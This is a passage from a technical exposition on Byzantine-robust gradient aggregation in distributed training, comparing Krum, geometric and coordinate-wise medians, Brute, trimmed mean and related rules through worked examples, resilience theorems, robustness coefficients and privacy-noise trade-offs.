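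In one set of experiments, ordinary averaging mostly diverged when corrupted workers reversed the average, while the geometric median still converged. When only the workers' data was corrupted, the geometric median did better than averaging for a linear model and about the same for two neural networks.

### The geometric median of means

Chen and colleagues reduce the noise before taking the median. The server divides the workers into k groups of equal size, fixed in advance, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. With k = 1 this is the plain average, and with k = n it is the ordinary geometric median. Bareilles and colleagues classify this method, median of means, as a meta-rule, a step that can improve the robustness of other rules.

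A single Byzantine worker can corrupt its group's average, so f of them can corrupt f groups. The median is reliable only if most groups contain no Byzantine worker, so the number of groups, k, must be greater than 2f. Larger groups give less noisy averages, but they leave fewer groups, so the median tolerates fewer Byzantine workers.

Grouping helps when attackers are few but can hurt when they are many. If only 3 of the 39 workers are Byzantine, thirteen groups of three are enough. The total spread of a sound group's average is 10/√3, or about 5.8, and the attackers can ruin at most 3 of the 13 groups. Using the total spread for r in the bound derived above, the largest possible error falls from about 10 to about 6. With nine Byzantine workers, the server needs at least 19 groups, most of them pairs. The spread then falls only to about 7, while the share of ruined inputs may rise from 23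 to 47 per cent, which raises the bound from 10.5 to about 16. Chen and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their own error bound, though they suspect it may come from their method of proof.

### The coordinate-wise median

The first coordinates of the seven gradients, in order, are −5, −5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so their median is 0.9. The median of the second coordinates is also 0.9. The coordinate-wise median is therefore (0.9, 0.9), which no worker sent. Without F and G it would have been (1.0, 1.0).

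If fewer than half the values in a coordinate are Byzantine, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values, because there are too few Byzantine values to fill the sorted list from either end to the middle. The breakdown point is again one half. Sorting the values in all d coordinates takes time proportional to dn log n, and faster selection methods reduce this to dn on average.

The coordinate-wise median treats each coordinate separately, so it can withstand a kind of corruption that defeats the other rules. Suppose that each worker's gradient has one corrupted number, in a different coordinate for each worker. Any rule that returns one of the inputs must then return a corrupted vector. The coordinate-wise median withstands this because at most one value in each coordinate is wrong. Xie and colleagues tested this with 20 workers by flipping bits in one of the 20 values in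 each of the first 1,000 coordinates. Only the coordinate-wise median and a variant that averages the values nearest to it withstood the attack. The result is relevant to faulty hardware, which may corrupt individual numbers instead of whole vectors.

The disadvantage of the coordinate-wise median is that it depends on the choice of axes. The coordinate-wise median of (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. If all three points are rotated by 45 degrees around the origin, their coordinate-wise median is 2.12 from it, whereas the average and the geometric median would rotate with the points. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give this example in the strategyproofness paper and also show that the coordinate-wise median can lie outside the convex hull of the inputs. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), so the server takes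 no step even though each of the three workers proposes one of length 1. The geometric median of these points is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as their average.

### Brute

Blanchard and colleagues' idea of searching for the tightest group of gradients later became a separate rule. El Mhamdi and colleagues call it Brute, and *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) calls it minimum-diameter averaging, or MDA. The server finds the group of n − f gradients with the smallest diameter and averages it. The rule needs n ≥ 2f + 1, slightly fewer workers than Krum requires.

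The seven gradients form 21 groups of five. The honest group has a diameter of 0.42, and every other group contains F or G and has a diameter of more than 8. Brute therefore returns (1.00, 1.04), which is exactly the average of the honest gradients.

The number of groups is n!/(f!(n − f)!), which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine. El Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one training step. At the same rate, checking the 212 million groups of the running example would take a fifth of a second. The number of parameters hardly affects the search, because the server computes the pairwise distances once and then works only with those. Brute is usable when f is small, and El Mhamdi and colleagues use it as a benchmark in experiments with few workers.

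### What the distance-based rules have in common

The table compares the rules on the seven gradients. The last column gives the distance from the honest average.

| Rule | Output | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (−0.71, −0.66) | 2.41 |
| Krum | A (1.00, 1.00) | 0.04 |
| Medoid | A (1.00, 1.00) | 0.04 |
| Geometric median | (0.94, 0.98) | 0.09 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.17 |
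| Brute | (1.00, 1.04) | 0.00 |

A is the medoid by a small margin. Its distances to the other gradients add up to 17.72, while those of E, which is nearer to the attackers, add up to 17.77. Krum and Brute separate the honest gradients from the attackers' more sharply because they use f to leave some gradients out. The three medians don't need f, which is an advantage when the server can only guess it.

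One example with two coordinates is weak evidence about which rule is best. When Xie and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest workers, the geometric median and Multi-Krum did as well as averaging, the coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid were slowest, although the gaps were small. This order is expected because Krum and the medoid keep all the noise in one worker's gradient, while the geometric median combines every worker's gradient. With many coordinates, the honest gradients lie at nearly equal distances from the centre, so the geometric median gives them nearly equal weights.

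Krum, Multi-Krum, the medoid, the geometric median and Brute all evaluate a gradient by its Euclidean distance to other points. This distance combines the differences in all d coordinates into one number, which doesn't show where the differences are. The coordinate-wise median handles each coordinate separately. It keeps each one within the range of the honest workers' values, but small errors in a million coordinates can still add up to a large error.

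## What Krum's resilience theorem proves and what it assumes

Errors that add up over many coordinates also limit what anyone has proved about Krum. Blanchard and colleagues showed that Krum's output points roughly along the true gradient on average if the honest gradients' total spread is small compared with the true gradient's length. For 39 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, the spread must be less than about one eighteenth of that length.

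### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

The theorem establishes a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient, G a random honest gradient with mean g, and F the aggregation rule's output when up to f of the n workers are Byzantine. The Byzantine vectors may depend on the honest ones in any way. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle 0° ≤ α < 90°, if it meets two conditions.

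1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0.
2. For p = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ᵖ is no larger than a fixed linear combination of products of honest moments whose exponents add up to p, such as E‖G‖² · E‖G‖² for p = 4.

E is the mean over the workers' random samples. The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. It is positive when the angle between them is less than 90°, so under the first condition, a small enough step in the opposite direction to the expected output lowers the cost.

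Blanchard and colleagues explain the angle α with a ball of radius r centered on the gradient g. If r is less than ‖g‖, the ball does not reach the origin, and every vector from the origin into the ball points within α of g. The angle is widest when the vector just touches the ball, so sin α = r/‖g‖. If the expected output E F lies in the ball, its inner product with g is at least ‖g‖² − r‖g‖, which equals (1 − sin α)‖g‖². For a gradient of length 1 and a radius of 0.5, α is 30° and the inner product is at least 0.5. If r exceeds ‖g‖, the ball contains the origin, and the expected output could point in the opposite direction from g.

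The inequality alone does not limit the angle between the expected output and g to α. For example, with g = (1, 0) and α = 30°, an expected output of (0.5, 10) satisfies the inequality but is 87° away from g. Krum's proof shows that its expected output lies in the ball of radius ‖g‖ sin α around g, so for Krum the angle is at most α.

The first condition concerns only the mean. A rule that could return a random honest gradient would satisfy it with α = 0, even though each output in the running example would typically be a distance of 10 from a true gradient of length 1. The second condition limits the size of the outputs so that rare, enormous ones cannot disrupt training. It covers powers of the output's length up to the fourth because the convergence proof tracks the square of ‖x‖², which includes the fourth power of the update's length.

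### The theorem

Suppose that the honest gradients are independent, with the same distribution, mean g and expected squared distance dσ² from g. Suppose also that n > 2f + 2. If

η(n, f) · σ√d < ‖g‖,

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ),

then Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient with sin α = η(n, f) · σ√d / ‖g‖.

In the running example, n − f is 30 and the fraction is (9 × 28 + 81 × 29)/19, or 136.9, so η is √(2 × (30 + 136.9)), or about 18.3. The guarantee therefore holds only when the spread is less than 1/18.3 of the gradient's length. At half that limit, α is 30°.

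With 39 workers, the factor η rises from 9.0 at f = 1 to 117 at f = 18, the largest f Krum allows. As workers join, η grows like n if the Byzantine share stays fixed and eventually like √n if f stays fixed.

The theorem does not require Gaussian noise. The noise coordinates may be correlated or differ in variance, since only their total variance, dσ², matters.

### How honest distances limit the damage

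The difficult case is when Krum selects a Byzantine gradient, since that vector can have any distribution. The proof bounds the vector's position using only distances between honest gradients.

1. Take the gradient that Krum selects and the average of its honest neighbours. At most f of the n − f − 2 neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. In the running example that is 19 of 28.
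2. If the selected gradient is honest, its expected squared distance from this average is at most 2dσ², the expected squared distance between two honest gradients.
3. If the selected gradient is a Byzantine vector B, its score is no higher than that of any honest gradient V. The squared distances from B to its honest neighbours therefore add up to no more than V's score.
4. V's score may itself include distances to Byzantine neighbours. But Krum's short neighbour lists always leave out an honest gradient at least as far from V as every neighbour, so its distance can replace each Byzantine distance in the score without lowering the total.
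5. The bound now contains only distances between honest gradients. Dividing by the number of B's honest neighbours gives an expected squared distance of at most

[(n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) · 2dσ².

6. Adding this bound for each of the f Byzantine workers, and 2dσ² for each of the n − f honest ones, gives η² · dσ².

The factor n − f − 1 enters in step 5 because any of the honest gradients could be the distant one, so the proof includes the distances to all of them. In the running example, the bound for one Byzantine vector is 30.4dσ², which corresponds to a distance of about 5.5 total spreads from the average of its honest neighbours. A similar argument bounds the length of B by a constant times the sum of the honest lengths, which gives the second condition.

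Much of the size of η comes from the proof rather than from Krum itself. Step 6 adds up bounds for all 39 workers, although Krum selects only one. The formula gives η = 8.8 even when f = 0, so the theorem requires a small spread even with no Byzantine workers. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether η could be smaller. *Fixing by Mixing* later proved an error bound for a slight variant of Krum that does not grow with n when the Byzantine share is fixed.

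The proof also has a gap. It treats the average of the selected gradient's honest neighbours as if its mean were g. Each honest gradient has mean g, but the neighbours are not a random sample of them. An attacker that places B to one side of the true gradient gets neighbours mostly from that side. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, bound the error of that average separately and obtain

E‖Krum − g‖² ≤ ( 6(n − f) + 4 · [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) · dσ².

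This closes the gap but raises the constant from 18.3 to about 27 in the running example. The form of the theorem does not change. The calculations below use the published 18.3.

Blanchard and colleagues extend the theorem to the version of Multi-Krum that selects repeatedly, with the same η, if n is large enough. Their argument holds only if η does not increase as workers are removed. But in the running example, removing one worker raises η from 18.3 to 18.4.

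### What the condition demands

With σ = 0.01 and a true gradient of length 1, the condition holds only for models with at most 29 parameters. Larger models need less noise per coordinate, and Blanchard and colleagues suggest using larger mini-batches to reduce it. Since σ falls with the square root of the batch size, if σ is 10 times too large, the batch must be 100 times larger.

| Parameters | Total spread | η times total spread | Necessary increase in batch size |
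|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.9 | none |
| 10,000 | 1 | 18 | 334 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 183 | 33,400 times |
| 1,000,000,000 | 316 | 5,780 | 33 million times |

If each worker in the running example started with 100 examples per batch, it would need to increase its batch size to more than 3.3 million. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so a worker could compute the exact gradient over the whole training set with far less computation.

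The table holds the length of the true gradient at 1 while d grows, which may be too pessimistic. If the extra coordinates carry signal as well as noise, ‖g‖ also grows like √d and the ratio stays the same. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) studies this ratio as the gradient noise scale, the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. It predicts that the noise scale depends only weakly on model size at a given loss, because the number of parameters cancels. It also predicts that larger models will have a higher noise scale in practice, but only because they reach a lower loss.

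The condition would be hard to meet even if model size made no difference. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the total spread equals the length of the gradient. Krum's theorem requires a batch size more than η² times the noise scale, and η² is 334 in the running example.

Other rules have conditions of the same form with different constants. Xie and colleagues prove one for the geometric median with the constant 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) · √(n − f), which is 15.6 in the running example, and one for the coordinate-wise median with the constant √(n − f), or 5.5. For Brute, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives √8 · f/(n − f), or 0.85, so Brute tolerates a spread slightly larger than the gradient's length. In the running example the spread is ten times that length, so even Brute would need batches 72 times as large.

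These conditions are sufficient, not necessary. When one fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, but Krum may still work against the attacks that actually occur.

### Identical distributions and a correct f

Honest gradients have the same distribution if every worker draws its examples at random from the same data, which a data centre can easily arrange. In federated learning, each phone holds its owner's data, so honest gradients differ even without sampling noise, and an unusual but honest user can look like an attacker. Larger batches do not remove these differences, which need separate fixes. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, note that the original analyses of Krum, the geometric median and several other rules assumed identical distributions.

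The theorem also assumes that the number of Byzantine workers does not exceed f. Suppose the server sets f to 9 but 11 workers are Byzantine. Each honest gradient's neighbour list has 28 places, but there are only 27 other honest gradients. The list must therefore include at least one Byzantine gradient, and step 4 of the proof no longer limits its distance. Krum may still select a good gradient, but the theorem does not cover this case.

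Setting f too high is safer but requires larger batches. With 39 workers, setting f = 18 would require a total spread below 1/117 of the gradient's length, and so batches about 41 times as large as with f = 9.

### Noise that remains when the gradient vanishes

The noise condition is hardest to satisfy towards the end of training. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise usually does not, because the gradients of individual examples still differ.

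Blanchard and colleagues' convergence theorem shows that the true gradient tends to zero with probability one. It assumes a smooth, non-negative cost and step sizes γₜ whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, as with γₜ = 1/t. It also assumes that the moments of the honest gradients do not grow too fast with the parameter norm ‖x‖, and that far from the origin the gradient points outward enough that descent brings the parameters back.

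Given these assumptions, the proof first shows that the parameters stay in a bounded region. In that region, the first resilience condition makes the cost fall on average by an amount proportional to γₜ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖², and the second keeps the random disturbances proportional to γₜ². Because the disturbances have a finite sum and the cost cannot fall below zero, the sum of γₜ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² must also be finite. The sum of γₜ alone is infinite, so the gradient cannot stay above any fixed positive length, and a further step shows that it converges to zero.

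But the theorem also assumes that η · σ(x)√d ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ · sin α at every x, where σ(x) is the noise at x. At a minimum of Q the gradient is zero, so the noise must be zero too. This can happen if the model fits every training example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls vanishing variance a non-standard assumption when discussing a related criterion. *Fall of Empires* (2019) objects that Krum's condition is never guaranteed when the variance is non-zero, and that it becomes less likely to hold as training converges.

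Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge the problem and interpret their result more modestly, as showing that training reaches a basin where the gradient has length at most η · σ√d and the cost is, in their words, "almost flat". Inside the basin, Byzantine workers may exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice. In the running example, the basin includes every point where the gradient is shorter than 183. With a gradient of length 1, training is already well inside it, so the theorem does not guarantee further progress.

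*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* turns this interpretation into a theorem. The theorem requires the noise condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold τ. It also assumes that single-example gradients have bounded length and that the cost has limited curvature. Under these assumptions, the smallest expected squared gradient length over T steps is at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks like (log T)/√T.

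Measurements on language models suggest that the noise can also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) moved the parameters of randomly initialised models in random directions, instead of training them, and found that gradient variance increased with distance from the starting point. It proposes raising the batch size as training moves away from initialisation. Larger batches would help Krum too, but would have to offset both the growing noise and the shrinking gradient.

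Newer variants of Krum still require this condition. *FORTA* (2025) adjusts the Krum scores using a separate estimate of how likely each worker is to be Byzantine, but its resilience proof requires a multiple of the noise, including the factor √d, to be smaller than the gradient.

### Corruption spread across workers

Krum's theorem assumes that all corrupted numbers come from at most f workers. The received gradients form a table with n rows, one for each worker, and d columns, one for each parameter. The theorem allows any damage in up to f rows but requires the other rows to be intact.

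Xie and colleagues define a broader property, dimensional Byzantine resilience. It has the same two conditions as (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, but up to f of the n values in each coordinate may be corrupt, and the affected workers may differ between coordinates. They prove that no rule that always returns one of its inputs, as Krum and the medoid do, can have this property, even when f = 1. Their counterexample is the case described earlier, in which each worker's gradient has one corrupted number, always in a different coordinate. Whichever gradient the rule returns, the attacker can make its inner product with the true gradient as negative as desired.

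A few corrupted numbers can cause such damage. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, 20 servers each held a share of the parameters, and an attacker on one server multiplied each received value by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05 per cent. In the running example, that server would hold 50,000 parameters, and about 25 values in every worker's gradient would be corrupt. Almost certainly, no worker's gradient would be intact. But a typical column would contain no false values, and the chance that 20 of its 39 values were false would be negligible. In the actual test, the coordinate-wise median and its averaging variant survived, while Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median failed.

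In the bit-flip test described earlier, Xie and colleagues varied f over the range that Krum allows for 20 workers, up to 8, and both Krum and Multi-Krum ended at bad solutions every time. The theory predicts this, because all 20 gradients contained errors.

A defective chip normally damages one worker's gradients, which the original theorem covers. The broader property matters when faults occur in the network or at the server's own interfaces, where they can affect every worker's message.

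Despite the name of the property, the proved guarantees depend on the number of parameters. In the running example, the theorem for the coordinate-wise median assumes that 5.5 · σ√d is less than ‖g‖. *Phocas* describes the guarantees for its coordinate-wise rules as dimension-free, but the bounds are multiples of the total variance dσ², which grows with d if σ is fixed.

### Privacy noise in every coordinate

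Some systems add noise to gradients because a server that sees a worker's gradient may be able to infer something about the examples used to compute it. Differential privacy limits such leaks by requiring that changing one example alters the probabilities of the possible outputs only slightly. Two numbers, ε and δ, set how large this change can be, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, examined what this does to Krum and similar rules. Each honest worker first ensures that its gradient is no longer than some maximum C. It then adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

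s = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε),

where b is the batch size. This adds ds² to the total variance, so Krum's condition becomes

η · √(dσ² + ds²) < ‖g‖.

The true gradient is no longer than C. Even without any sampling noise, the condition can therefore hold only if η · s√d < C. Here C cancels, which leaves

b > η√d · 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

In the running example, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε just below 1 (the weakest privacy in the paper's range), each worker would need about 194,000 examples per batch.

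The necessary batch size grows like √(nd) for Krum and like √d for Brute at a fixed Byzantine share. Guerraoui and colleagues illustrate the Brute case with ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, which would need batches of more than 5,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* proves that with any amount of privacy noise, no aggregation rule can meet the original condition throughout the parameter space. The noise keeps the variance at or above ds² everywhere, but the gradient of a smooth cost becomes arbitrarily short near a minimum. Close enough to the minimum, the gradient is too short relative to the noise to meet the condition, whatever the rule's constant. Ordinary sampling noise causes the same failure unless it vanishes at the minimum, whereas privacy noise does not vanish there.

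The conflict also appeared in experiments, but it was less absolute. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using Brute with 11 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. With batches of 50, training withstood either the attacks or the privacy noise alone, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, training withstood both together. Batches of 10 were enough when there were no attacks or privacy noise.

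The follow-up study trained a network with 79,510 parameters to classify pictures of clothing, using 15 workers and several aggregation rules, including Krum. In the harder settings, each worker needed batches of at least 1,000 images to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with batches of about 50. With six Byzantine workers, the strongest privacy and the more damaging of two attacks, accuracy stayed well below 60 per cent even with batches of 1,500, compared with about 84 per cent without attackers or privacy noise. In other settings the model learned reasonably well even though the relaxed noise condition did not hold. The study gives two possible reasons: the condition is stricter than necessary, and known attacks are weaker than the worst case. A note later added to the paper calls (α, f)-Byzantine resilience a restrictive model and refers readers to an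 analysis with a more general definition.

A lower bound from 2026 helps to separate the cost of privacy from the cost of Byzantine workers. Xiang and colleagues consider algorithms that protect each user's entire dataset and whose honest users hold different data. For any such algorithm, in the worst case, the expected squared length of the final gradient is at least of the order of

(f/n) · H² + (1 + f/n) · dH² · log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²),

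where H measures how much the honest users' gradients differ. The privacy term grows with d under every aggregation rule, but it does so even when f = 0. Nine Byzantine workers among 39 only about double it. Xiang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error matches this order for strongly convex costs, so in their setting most of the dependence on dimension is a price of privacy that training would pay without any attackers.

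## Comparing the rules by their worst-case error

Krum's resilience theorem gives a guarantee only when the noise is below a limit. Most training exceeds that limit, so the theorem cannot be used to rank the rules there. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a criterion that has no noise limit. It compares the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest gradients with how much those gradients differ from one another.

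### The robustness coefficient

Take any group S of n − f received vectors. Let V̄_S be their average and Var(S) their mean squared distance from it. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄_S‖² ≤ κ · Var(S)

for every possible list of n vectors and every group S. The group stands for the honest workers, and the inequality must hold for all groups because the server doesn't know which workers are honest.

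In the seven-gradient example, the honest gradients have a variance of 0.038. Krum's output has a squared distance of 0.0016 from their average, so the ratio of squared distance to variance is about 0.04. For the plain average of all seven gradients, the ratio is about 150, and the attackers could make it arbitrarily large.

If a rule is (f, κ)-robust for one value of κ, it is also robust for every larger value, so a proof of robustness gives only an upper bound on the smallest κ that works. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient κ*, which has a single value for each rule given n and f, as the largest ratio that any list of vectors and any group can produce. The ratio from any one example is a lower bound on κ*, but proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every list and group.

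Unlike the angle-based guarantee, the definition involves no probabilities, so it also covers honest workers that hold different data. But its variance is summed over all coordinates, so a small κ can still allow a large error in a large model.

The newer bounds are also tighter than the older theorem's where both apply. For 39 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, Krum's coefficient is at most 8.33. Krum's typical distance from the true gradient is then at most about 3.0 total spreads, including the error in the honest average. The original theorem's bound was 18.3 total spreads. With a million parameters, the batches in the running example would have to grow by a factor of about 900 instead of 33,400.

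The coefficient κ also determines how much error can remain after training. Suppose each worker computes the exact gradient on its own data, and the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds G². *Fixing by Mixing* proves that T steps of gradient descent reach a point where the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. More steps do not reduce the first term, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/n)G².

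*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) shows that the server can treat a robust aggregate as a gradient with bounded error, so the existing theory of descent with inexact gradients applies. The paper also considers workers whose gradients can differ more when ‖∇Q‖ is larger, with a variance of up to G² + B²‖∇Q‖². In that case, its guarantee for gradient descent requires κB² < 1, so it does not cover a rule whose coefficient κ is too large.

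### A limit for every rule

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.43 in the running example. To see why, suppose that 30 workers send the number 0 and nine send 1.

If the nine workers that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest workers all sent 0. Their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return 0. But the nine may be honest, and the Byzantine workers may be nine of those that sent 0. The honest average is then 0.3 and the honest variance 0.21. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it again returns 0. Its squared error is 0.09, so the coefficient must be at least 0.09/0.21, or about 0.43.

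### The known bounds

The table includes the *trimmed mean*, which removes the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f. It also includes the *Huber rule* of Gaucher and colleagues, which starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it towards the received vectors. At each step, a vector's pull equals its distance from the current guess, capped at the distance of the 2f-th farthest vector.

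| Rule | Lower bound on κ* | Upper bound on κ* | n = 39, f = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | f/(n − 2f) | none | at least 0.43 |
| Krum | (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n; (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.73 to 8.33 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 4f/(n − 2f) if n > 3f | (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)² | 1.71 to 5.22 |
| Geometric median | same as Krum | 4 · ((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 1.73 to 8.16 |
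| Coordinate-wise median | same as Krum | 4 · ((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 1.73 to 8.16 |
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.43 to 3.67 |
| Huber rule, after many steps | f/(n − 2f) | 2f/(n − 3f) if n > 3f | 0.43 to 1.50 |

Bareilles and colleagues proved the bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* proved the upper bounds for the two medians and the trimmed mean. It also proved an earlier upper bound for Krum, 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 8.57 here. Both papers analyse the version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original.

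Formulas copied from one paper to another are not always reliable. Gaucher and colleagues' summary tables have an extra factor of 6 in Krum's formula, which would raise 8.57 to 21.4. Bareilles and colleagues reverse the inequality sign in the Multi-Krum bound in their main theorem, although their proofs establish an upper bound. Some papers also use a different scale, such as Bolatov and colleagues', which defines the coefficient with plain distances instead of squared ones. The geometric median's coefficient is then 2.86, the square root of 8.16.

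The ranges for Krum, Multi-Krum and the medians overlap too much to rank these rules. Bareilles and colleagues list the exact coefficients of the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean as open problems. In the running example, only the Huber rule has a clearly better worst case than Krum, Multi-Krum and both medians, because its upper bound of 1.50 is below their lower bounds. With ten Byzantine workers instead of nine, its upper bound would be 2.22 and the comparison would be inconclusive.

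The geometric median's total distance to all n vectors is no larger than that of the honest average. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the honest average is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the mean distance of the honest gradients from that average. Squaring this factor gives the geometric median's bound in the table. For single numbers the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the bound also holds for the coordinate-wise median in each coordinate. Squared errors and variances both add up over coordinates, so the coordinate-wise median satisfies the same bound in any dimension.

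### Two clusters and a single choice

Krum's lower bound comes from an example with two distinct inputs. Suppose 19 workers send 1 and 20 send 0, and all nine Byzantine workers send 0. Then 19 of the 30 honest workers send 1 and 11 send 0.

Krum compares each vector with the 30 nearest, including itself. For a worker that sent 0, these are 20 zeros and 10 ones, so the squared distances add up to 10. For a worker that sent 1, they are 19 ones and 11 zeros, so the squared distances add up to 11. Krum therefore returns 0, although the honest average is 19/30. The squared error is (19/30)², which is 19/11, or about 1.73, times the honest variance of (19 × 11)/30². The Byzantine workers only had to send 0, which turned the smaller honest group into a majority.

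Both medians also return 0, because more than half the inputs are 0, so the same lower bound applies to them. *Fixing by Mixing* had already used a similar example to show that the coefficients of all three rules stay above a fixed constant no matter how few workers are Byzantine.

With one Byzantine worker among 39, the lower bound for every rule falls to 0.03, but Krum's own lower bound is still 1 because Krum has to return one of its inputs. If the honest gradients form two equal clusters, their average lies halfway between the clusters, and every gradient Krum can choose is one standard deviation away. Ordinary noise in a million coordinates also gives a ratio of about 1, because every honest gradient then lies about one total spread from the honest average.

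Two tight clusters are a much less typical case for the geometric median. When the noise is independent across workers, the median cancels most of it, but the coefficient doesn't reflect this because it measures only the error in the worst arrangement. Two rules with similar coefficients can therefore perform very differently in ordinary training.

### Why Multi-Krum is robust

In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues were the first to show that Multi-Krum's coefficient is finite. They define the score as the mean of the squared distances instead of the sum.

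1. The selected gradients have the lowest scores, so their average score is no higher than that of the honest gradients. An honest gradient's score covers its n − f nearest vectors, so it can't exceed the gradient's mean squared distance to the n − f honest ones. Averaged over the honest workers, this distance is exactly twice the honest variance.
2. A gradient with a low score must lie fairly close to the honest average. Its n − f nearest vectors and the n − f honest ones have at least n − 2f members in common, or 21 of 30 in the running example. The gradient is close to these shared members, and they can't all be far from the honest average.
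3. Together, these two facts give the bound (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), for every m. Krum is the case m = 1.
4. For larger m, the proof treats the selected honest and Byzantine gradients separately. At most f of the m are Byzantine, and each has a weight of only 1/m in the average, so their influence falls as m grows.

In the running example, the fourth step improves on the third once m reaches 21. The bound is 5.65 for m = 28 and 5.22 for m = 30. When very few workers are Byzantine, the improvement starts once m reaches about 17 per cent of n.

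In the example that gives the corresponding lower bound, nine honest workers send −1, the other 21 honest workers send 0, and the nine Byzantine workers send a number just below 1. The zeros have the lowest scores, and the Byzantine vectors are slightly closer to them than the honest −1s are. Multi-Krum with m = 30 therefore keeps the zeros and all nine Byzantine vectors, and drops the nine honest −1s. The output is about 0.3 instead of the honest mean of −0.3, which gives a ratio of 1.71.

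The published upper bound is loose when there are few attackers. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average of honest gradients and makes no error, but the bound is 1. A small change to the fourth step fixes this when m = n − f. The honest gradients' deviations from their own average sum to zero, so the sum over the selected honest gradients is the negative of the sum over those left out, of which there are at most f. The bound then falls from 5.22 to 3.36 in the running example, and from 1.59 to 0.18 with a single Byzantine worker. Unlike Krum's, Multi-Krum's worst-case error shrinks in proportion as attackers become rarer.

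### When the server misjudges f

All these bounds assume that f is set correctly. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* also derives bounds for when f is set to a wrong value, f̂.

If f̂ is too low, a rule may lose all protection. In the paper's example, ten Byzantine workers all send the same huge number to a trimmed mean with f̂ = 9. The rule removes nine of the ten copies and averages the last one with 20 honest values, so the attackers can move the result as far as they like.

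Krum has a little more slack, but it also fails. Suppose that f̂ = 9, that 11 of the 39 workers are Byzantine, and that all 28 honest workers send 0. One attacker sends a number R, and the other ten send a number D that is more than 14 times as large. Each score covers 30 vectors including the gradient itself, so an honest worker's score must include both R and one copy of D. R's score includes the 28 zeros and one copy of D. R is closer to D than the zeros are, which lowers its score by more than its distance from the zeros raises it. Krum therefore returns R, and the attackers can make R as large as they want if they increase D with it.

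Setting f̂ too high has a limited cost. A rule that can withstand f̂ Byzantine workers must ignore any f̂ vectors that disagree with an otherwise unanimous group, even if some of them are honest. Its coefficient against f actual attackers is therefore at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With nine Byzantine workers among 39, this limit rises from 0.43 at f̂ = 9 to 1.5 at f̂ = 18. The paper's upper bound for Krum, 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂), rises from 8.57 to 15. The two medians do not use f̂, but because they can withstand any minority, the limit for the largest possible setting, f̂ = 19, applies to them. That limit is 19/11, or 1.73, the same as in the two-cluster example.

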